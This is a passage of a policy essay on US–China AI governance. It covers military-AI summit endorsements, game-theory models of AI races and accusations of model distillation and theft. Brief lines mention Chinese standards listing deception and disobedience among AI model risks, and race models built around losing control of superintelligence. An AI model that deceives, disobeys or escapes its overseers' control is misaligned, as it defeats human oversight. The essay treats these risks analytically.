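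That text, the *Call to Action* (REAIM, 2023), was easy to accept. In most of its 25 points, the endorsers recognise, acknowledge or welcome something. They also said they would work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with military AI, and they invited states to write national strategies and exchange good practice. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that human rights experts criticised the text for not addressing weapons that can kill without human intervention.

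When the summit moved to Seoul in September 2024, Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). A deputy director-general ranks below a vice minister and usually below an ambassador. China took part in the ministers' discussion but did not support the resulting *Blueprint for Action*, which 61 countries supported, including the United States. About 30 other countries, including India and Israel, also declined, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

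The press concentrated on nuclear weapons. The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggested that the summit had been about nothing else. The blueprint had 20 clauses and was not legally binding. Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) quotes the nuclear passage, in which the endorsers called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

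This passage was probably not the main obstacle, since Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use with Joe Biden in Lima two months later. Beijing may still have disliked the blueprint's wording, which was broader because "informing" a decision could include early-warning and intelligence software. But China also did not endorse the text of the 2026 summit, which had no nuclear passage.

When journalists asked why China had not endorsed the 2024 text, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning pointed to Xi's own initiative on AI governance and gave no reason for the decision, Fox News (2024) reported. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggested two reasons: China may not want to slow down its military while trying to catch up with the American one, and it prefers texts negotiated at the UN to those it sees as Western-led. China already preferred the UN in 2023 but endorsed that year's text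 anyway, so this preference can't be the whole explanation.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome document, the *Pathways to Action*. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* noted that both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Li Chijiang, another deputy director-general for arms control, led the Chinese one. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the document on the day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number later rose to 45, going by the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) called it the first text in the series without either superpower. China had endorsed the 2023 text, although Waldersee wrote that it had stayed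 out of both earlier ones.

The new document was more practical. REAIM (2026) asked states to consider assessing risks before they deploy military AI, carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and report incidents. It also encouraged them to name an official responsible for the subject and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this was voluntary, and information sharing had an exception for national security. Even so, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

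A change of government is probably the main reason for the US shift. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, traced it to a UN vote in October 2025, when the Trump administration opposed a resolution on military AI that Washington had previously supported. The administration objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Tension with European allies may also have contributed, since several delegates in A Coruña said it had made some countries hesitant to sign anything.

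The fullest Chinese explanation for not signing comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at the Beijing Daily, whose article Geopolitechs summarised in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin argued that phrases such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the rules could lock in the lead of Western militaries, and that China needed room to develop its own systems. The first reason conflicts with the other two, because a text too vague to mean anything would not hold China back. Jin also made a stronger argument, about verification. No state can easily check what software a rival has put in its weapons, so each fears being the only one to hold back.

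China did not endorse the A Coruña text, but it did not reject everything in it. The endorsers had agreed that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China also took part in the first UN meeting on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026, where its disarmament ambassador spoke.

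### Has rank predicted commitment?

The table compares the four AI summits with the three military ones. None of the texts was legally binding, so the last column lists the requests in each text.

| Forum | Chinese delegate | US delegate | Who endorsed | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science | Vice President Kamala Harris; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | Cooperation on understanding the risks of frontier AI |
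| AI Seoul Summit, ministers' meeting, May 2024 | Government delegation | Government delegation | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Vice President JD Vance | 58 countries and two regional bodies, including China but not the US | Wider access to AI; work on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | 91 countries and organisations, including China and the US | Voluntary cooperation |
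| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Tan Jian, ambassador | Bonnie Jenkins, under secretary of state, spoke | More than 50 countries, including China and the US | National strategies; exchange of good practice |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Ma Shengkun, deputy director-general | Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke | 61 countries, including the US but not China | Human control over nuclear use; compliance with international law |
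| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Li Chijiang, deputy director-general | Smaller delegation than in 2024 | 45 countries, without China or the US | Risk assessments, legal reviews, audit trails |

The Chinese column shows that China endorsed the text each time an ambassador or anyone more senior led its delegation, and declined both times it sent a deputy director-general. Rank may not explain the difference, because both refusals came from the military series, where China has more to hide and the foreign ministry has no control over the forces concerned. Beijing may also have decided not to endorse before it chose its delegation, in which case it had no reason to send anyone senior.

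The American column has no such pattern. The United States sent a vice president to Bletchley and endorsed the joint statement, sent another to Paris and did not endorse, and endorsed in New Delhi with only a science adviser there. The rank of China's delegates also doesn't follow its stated priorities very closely. Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for AI governance, yet China sent an ambassador-level delegate to the UN dialogue in July 2026.

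The content of each document explains China's choices better. China endorsed the four broadest documents but not the three that went furthest on thresholds, nuclear control or military procedure. This pattern doesn't hold for the United States, which endorsed two of those three in 2024 under Biden and rejected the mild Paris statement under Trump.

Endorsement is also a weak measure of commitment, because none of the four texts China endorsed required it to change a domestic rule. The table has only seven cases, one without a named Chinese delegate and only one with a vice premier. That is too little evidence to predict what China would do if it sent someone of Zhang's rank to negotiate binding limits on Chinese companies.

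## How rivalry changes the decision to join

Two governments can both fear an AI accident and still decline to talk about preventing one. Each might gain from the talks, but one of them may refuse because the other would gain more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

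U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from an agreement, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state worries about falling behind. U is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for that worry. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. If staying out is worth nothing, the state joins whenever U is above zero.

Suppose that a safety exchange is worth 4 to each of two states, but that knowledge worth 1 leaks from the leader to the follower. The leader then gains 3 and the follower gains 5. If k is the weight each state gives to the gap between its rival's gain and its own, the leader's utility is 3 − k(5 − 3), or 3 − 2k, so it refuses to join once k exceeds 1.5. The follower's utility is 5 + 2k, so it always joins. Without the leak, both gain 4 and both join at any k.

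| Illustrative case | Leader gains | Follower gains | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with a leak of 1 | 3 | 5 | The leader, once k exceeds 1.5 |
| Same exchange, leak of 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | The leader, once k exceeds 3.5 |
| Same exchange, no leak | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Exchange worth 10 to each, leak of 1 | 9 | 11 | The leader, once k exceeds 4.5 |
| Common limit on new models | 4 | 2 | The follower, once k exceeds 1 |

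Negotiators can't do much about how dangerous AI is, but they can choose topics where less information leaks. Halving the leak helps nearly as much here as making the exchange two and a half times as valuable. A common limit on new models makes the follower the reluctant one instead of the leader, because the limit is worth more to the leader, whose lead it preserves. China's absence from the Seoul text on risk thresholds fits this, although its exclusion from the leaders' session may have mattered as much.

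The formula's weak point is k. Halás notes in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains* that the original theory never formalised it. An analyst can explain any refusal afterwards by saying that k was high, so the formula is more useful for describing refusals than for predicting them.

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, objected that Grieco made cooperation look too hard. According to a project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Snidal argued that two states cooperate more easily when other states are outside the arrangement. This helps little with frontier AI, where no third country comes close to the United States and China. According to the same summary, Snidal's result also fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed, and preventing a global accident is partly such a good. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International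 Cooperation*, an exchange that Cambridge University Press put online in 2013, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument.

The formula also leaves out domestic politics. It treats a government as a single decision-maker with one value of k, but American cabinet members openly disagreed over chip sales in November 2026. It covers only one deal, although Trump and Xi planned four meetings that year, which gave each a chance to punish the other's bad faith. It also assumes that everyone knows which country leads. China leads in open-weight models, trails by a few months in test scores and is far behind in computing power, so which country's knowledge would leak to the other could depend on the subject.

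### What models of an AI race add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two equal countries, including the risk of a catastrophe that both want to avoid. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of winning, but less than one half.

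A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each will hold back if it expects the other to. With illustrative values of 10 for A, 4 for B and 0.2 for x, the game changes from one to the other at c = 1.8. Talks can help most in the coordination game, because each country needs only assurance that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues think this assurance requires ways to verify what the other country is doing.

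In a repeated version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Two countries can then maintain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently when the other cheats, as long as restraint benefits them enough in the meantime. The threat is weaker if AGI is likely to arrive soon, because there may be no later round to carry it out in. Under this model, governments that wait until AGI looks close will find restraint harder to arrange.

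*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause. It assumes, based on expert surveys, that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe. It expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little doubt about the technology, both states race when the harm is below about 1.6 times that value (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust). Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). If the paper's measure of technological uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 times, because each state is less sure that racing will succeed.

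The paper's fourth world, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the follower races to catch up. This reverses Grieco's case of a leaking exchange, in which the leader was reluctant, because the states here are bargaining over speed, not information. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mainly from American polls and Western institutions, so it is little guide to opinion in Beijing.

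In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a shared disaster starts when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only equilibrium in their main analysis if that risk is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. In between, either can happen. When one firm leads under pacing, it eventually stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. A company might accept that, but an American president would find it hard to defend letting China catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China, though they model firms that care only about profit.

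Some models leave out the harm that an accident would do to both countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each country values its own capability minus a fraction of its rival's, and concludes that both cut safety to the minimum. A fraction of 0.6 is equivalent to a k of 1.5 in Grieco's terms. The conclusion that both countries minimize safety depends on leaving out the shared harm. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including such risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

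### How dangerous do people in China think AI is?

The results of these models depend on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be. Chinese leaders' public statements suggest serious concern. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. Both examples come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research group that favours international coordination and chose statements that support its case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described AI safety as a potential policy priority in China, but second to economic growth.

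The Chinese public supports AI regulation but prefers national rules to international ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.59 out of 7 in China and 5.40 in the United States. Each person also compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation. In China the preference for safety was weaker and not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international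 rules.

Other surveys find more optimism in China than in the United States. In a KPMG survey, 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University for *Survey* in April 2024. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. This doesn't contradict the support for regulation, because people can expect AI to be good overall and still want rules for it.

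There is less evidence about the views of the people who build the models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that interviewees who knew Chinese AI research said many researchers there doubted AI would rapidly improve itself. This is second-hand and comes from a few people. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to address them, and predicts contradictory answers. If Chinese laboratories think runaway AI is a remote prospect, their advice to the government could matter more than a statement in a speech by Xi.

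### Arguments about talking to a rival

Some critics think a rival will use talks to gain time by making promises it won't keep. Truss made this argument about China before Bletchley, and the American diplomats Drexel cited had a related complaint. Jin Liang of the *Beijing Daily* raised a similar concern about military AI. Hunter Ash, a defender of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks a treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce".

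Rivalry is a reason against promising to slow down when no one can verify the promise, but governments can exchange testing methods or report accidents without making one. A rival gains time from talks only if the other side holds back during them, and the United States did not delay its new chip rules for the Shenzhen meeting.

Others charge that powerful countries use safety as an excuse to keep technology from the rest. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Wu Zhaohui had hinted at the same complaint at Bletchley. A similar American complaint is aimed at companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Cory Doctorow, who warn that intervention could mainly protect the firms already leading.

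Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the Security Council a partial answer to this objection when he proposed starting with measures that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would not stop a country from using AI in its hospitals or factories. The objection is stronger against the extensive testing that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also want, which Roytburg observes is easiest for rich companies to afford.

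Talks may also reveal a rival's fears and capabilities. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, considers this a reason to hold them. Talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", she said in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese participant writing in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* had learned from such contacts that experts on both sides share many concerns. Before Bletchley, Bob Seely had pointed out the drawback that China would also be watching.

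Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read that too, and may send delegates with instructions to say very little. The models support different conclusions about openness. Roussel and colleagues expect states to pause more readily when they are unsure how far ahead or behind they are. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Both could be right, so the most useful exchange might let each side learn quickly that the other had begun a large training run, without disclosing how good the resulting model was.

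The last argument is that the leader should widen its lead before it bargains. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent said after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump put it as "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The idea predates his administration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a journalistic account of private conversations in which Biden's senior officials said they were trying to keep China from getting ahead. Governments that join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain club, support a milder form of the idea. Jin makes the equivalent argument for the follower, claiming that China needs room to develop its own military systems.

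Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the argument undermines itself, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it increases the danger of both war between great powers and losing control of it. They regard the race as a trust problem that states can solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that cooperation can also reduce the risk of a rival gaining such an advantage.

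Roussel's formulas suggest that a wider lead would make it easier for Washington, the leader, to pause but harder for Beijing, the follower. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 73%, it will match a pause when the harm from losing control exceeds about 0.4 times the value of a safe win, down from 1.6. The follower's threshold rises to 2.8. A wider lead is also difficult to keep when Chinese companies match American scores within months and publish their models' weights.

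### Export controls and the Shenzhen meeting

Export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and related services to another country, are the main link between the rivalry and the talks. China wants the United States to loosen them, which Roytburg called one of Xi's top requests for the September 2026 summit in Washington. But after Shenzhen, the best chip Chinese companies could buy was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and only with a licence. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to Lawder and Chiacu. If so, China would probably give little in return for more H200s, and Washington would have to offer something better.

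The United States can sensibly refuse to trade chips for safety promises, because it couldn't take the chips back if China later broke its promise. In Grieco's formula, k measures how much a state minds a rival's relative gains. Selling the chips would knowingly strengthen a rival, so a leading state with a high k would agree only in return for restraint it could verify. But refusing to sell leaves American negotiators with less to offer for any limit that China would find burdensome.

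On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been avoiding the limits by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule requires those data centres to get an American licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion to China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that it gives the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wide discretion over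 which buyers need more safeguards.

Domestic politics may explain the timing better than any plan for the summit. Bessent had already challenged Lutnick over chip sales in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department had promised in early 2025 to replace a Biden-era rule but did nothing until it issued the new restrictions, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Bessent's department therefore helped write the chip restrictions while he was preparing the AI dialogue with China.

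Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen. China had also gone to Bletchley in 2023, two weeks after an earlier tightening of chip rules, so new rules do not automatically end talks. But Xi had unusually strong reasons to keep the Shenzhen meeting, because he was hosting the APEC summit and trade was also on the agenda. A routine meeting of AI experts would be much easier for Beijing to call off.

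The rivalry appears to have affected what the talks covered more than whether they took place. In September Trump agreed to an incident channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Warning the other side about an accident barely reduces the leader's advantage, whereas a limit on new models could set either side back a great deal.

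## Accusations of spying and model copying

American officials use the word "theft" for several ways Chinese companies might learn from American AI, and the evidence for them varies greatly. An employee can copy confidential files, or a hacker can break into a company's network. A rival laboratory can use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Anyone can also legally read published research or download an open-weight model. A host needs to know which of these it is worried about.

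### Insider theft: the case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files covered the chips, other hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

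Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To convict him of espionage, the jury also had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, he had written that he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power.

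In August, Judge Vince Chhabria decided that this was not enough to support the espionage convictions and threw them out, but he upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government or that Ding meant to give the government any secrets. He said the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

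The State Department nevertheless sanctioned his business network on October 19, targeting Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. It used a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the sanctioned firms' shares or bonds.

The court record supports the claim that a Google employee stole valuable AI secrets while planning a business in China. It does not show that the Chinese state directed him or received anything. Beijing generally responds to accusations of technology theft by saying that Washington politicises trade in technology and uses baseless excuses to smear Chinese companies.

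### Hacking, alleged by both governments

Hacking could do the most damage, because a thief who took a closed model's weights would have the whole model. No American court is known to have found that Chinese hackers stole a frontier model's weights. Courts have also tested few of the older hacking accusations. In 2014 an American grand jury indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking into industrial companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, but none of the officers has stood trial. China said the United States had fabricated the charges.

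China makes similar accusations. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre said that American attackers had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 AI chips, meaning hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they existed. The accusation suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, partly through employees' phones.

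No independent court has tested these Chinese claims, but some evidence supports the general complaint. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and reported in 2014 describe how the agency broke into Huawei's servers. American officials say that they spy for national security and do not pass trade secrets to American companies. That distinction may do little to reassure a Chinese official who is deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

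### Distillation: the numbers alleged

Distillation can be done by sending a stronger model a large number of questions, without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

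OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had distilled its models. It made a similar accusation in February 2026. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on access from certain regions. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

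Anthropic's figures imply an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account. They indicate the scale of the alleged activity but not how much the Chinese models improved, which would depend on the questions asked and how the companies used the answers. The figures also come from the company that claims to be the victim. Anthropic is well placed to detect suspicious accounts because it can see its own traffic, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check who controlled those accounts.

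The American government took up the accusation in April. Kratsios's memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns, known as NSTM-4, committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies and helping to coordinate their defences. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

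These are accusations by companies and officials, not court findings. It is unclear what law a distiller would break. Critics of the American position point out that a model's output has no copyright. Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a contract matter, though using false identities to get around a ban could raise other legal issues. An American court might find some of this conduct unlawful without considering it theft.

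### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On July 22, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train Kimi K3.

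A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", he joked, according to Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). His reply works well against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable to refine a nearly finished model, which a developer can do late in training and in much less time.

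Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian suggested. Anthropic announced Fable on June 9, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and American export controls disrupted foreign use of it later that month. Moonshot could have gained access before the disruption or used older Claude models. This doesn't show that it did either, and Chow reported that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it.

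Not all American companies backed the charge. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That week, the British and American government testing institutes reported in a joint evaluation that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyberattacks. This is only weak evidence against copying, since a distilled model mainly learns the skills its developer asks the original model about.

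Kratsios said that "legitimate" distillation had a vital role in open AI development, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable. This distinction lets Washington punish Moonshot without banning the open-weight models that many American businesses use. Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which would largely cut off the listed companies from American technology.

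China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had "no legal backing", and it too cited the short interval between the releases. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. The comparison is imperfect, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights under licences that allow others to build on them. The ministry threatened to respond to any sanctions, but ended by asking the United States to strengthen dialogue on AI.

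### Learning from open work

Much of what Chinese and American developers know about each other's methods comes from published papers. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

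Chinese and American developers learn from each other. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, which made it much easier to train models with many layers, and developers everywhere adopted them. American companies now benefit from Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese commerce ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access. Such cases don't involve theft, but a government may still regret how much its rival gains. It can reduce that gain by restricting publication, but this would also slow down its own researchers.

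### How an accusation reaches the meeting room

After an accusation, politicians may press the host of a forum to withdraw an invitation, as Truss did before Bletchley, or the host may admit the accused country to fewer sessions. The State Department has also sent a cable telling American diplomats around the world to raise concerns about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with other governments, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. Some of those governments will host AI meetings, but there is no public sign that any of them has dropped China from a guest list because of the cable.

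Visa restrictions and official warnings against travel can keep technical experts out of a delegation even when neither government boycotts a meeting. In 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had ties to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. The United States must generally admit government delegates to UN meetings in New York, where the UN dialogue on AI will meet in 2027, but an engineer from a Chinese company has less protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly in case they revealed secrets.

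The accused government can also withdraw from talks. After the United States indicted Chinese army officers in 2014, China suspended a working group on cyber issues that the two countries had set up a year earlier. Talks resumed in another form in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise.

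| Accusation | Next relevant meeting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US indicts five Chinese officers, May 2014 | US–China cyber working group | China suspended the group |
| British spying row, September 2023 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | China attended, with limited access |
| OpenAI accuses DeepSeek, January 2025 | Paris summit, February 2025 | China attended and sent a vice premier |
| China accuses the NSA of hacking, October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan, October 2025 | Both attended |
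| Kratsios's memo, April 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | Both attended |
| Dispute over Kimi K3, July 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Both attended and agreed on an AI dialogue |
| Allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both attended |

The last of these cases consists only of spying allegations, reported by Lawder and Chiacu, involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and a Chinese national. Bessent said the matter did not come up between Trump and Xi, who still reached their agreement on military AI. The allegations had more effect in Washington, where Bessent and Lutnick then disagreed over how tightly to restrict chips.

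Only the 2014 accusation clearly reduced attendance, by stopping the meetings. Unlike in most of the later cases, Washington had charged serving officers of the Chinese state, and the working group dealt with the subject of the charges. When the accused is a company, Beijing can defend it and still attend. Four of the other meetings were between presidents, who had much more than AI to discuss.

The table may make the talks look more resilient than they are, because it omits invitations that hosts never sent and experts who never applied for a visa. Changes in the talks' content are also hard to detect. For example, the Kimi dispute was not the reported reason for Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September, though it might look like the cause.

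China has stayed in multilateral forums despite the accusations. In July 2026, less than three months after Kratsios's memo, it sent a "massive delegation" of officials and executives to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026). Later that month, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The accusations give China some reason to attend, because they help it present itself to developing countries as the more open supplier.

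### What would a safety exchange give away?

None of the accusations of theft from American AI companies described here concerns a safety meeting. Ding copied files at work, and the alleged distillers used online accounts. But past cases can't show whether more technical talks would leak information, because governments have held few of them.

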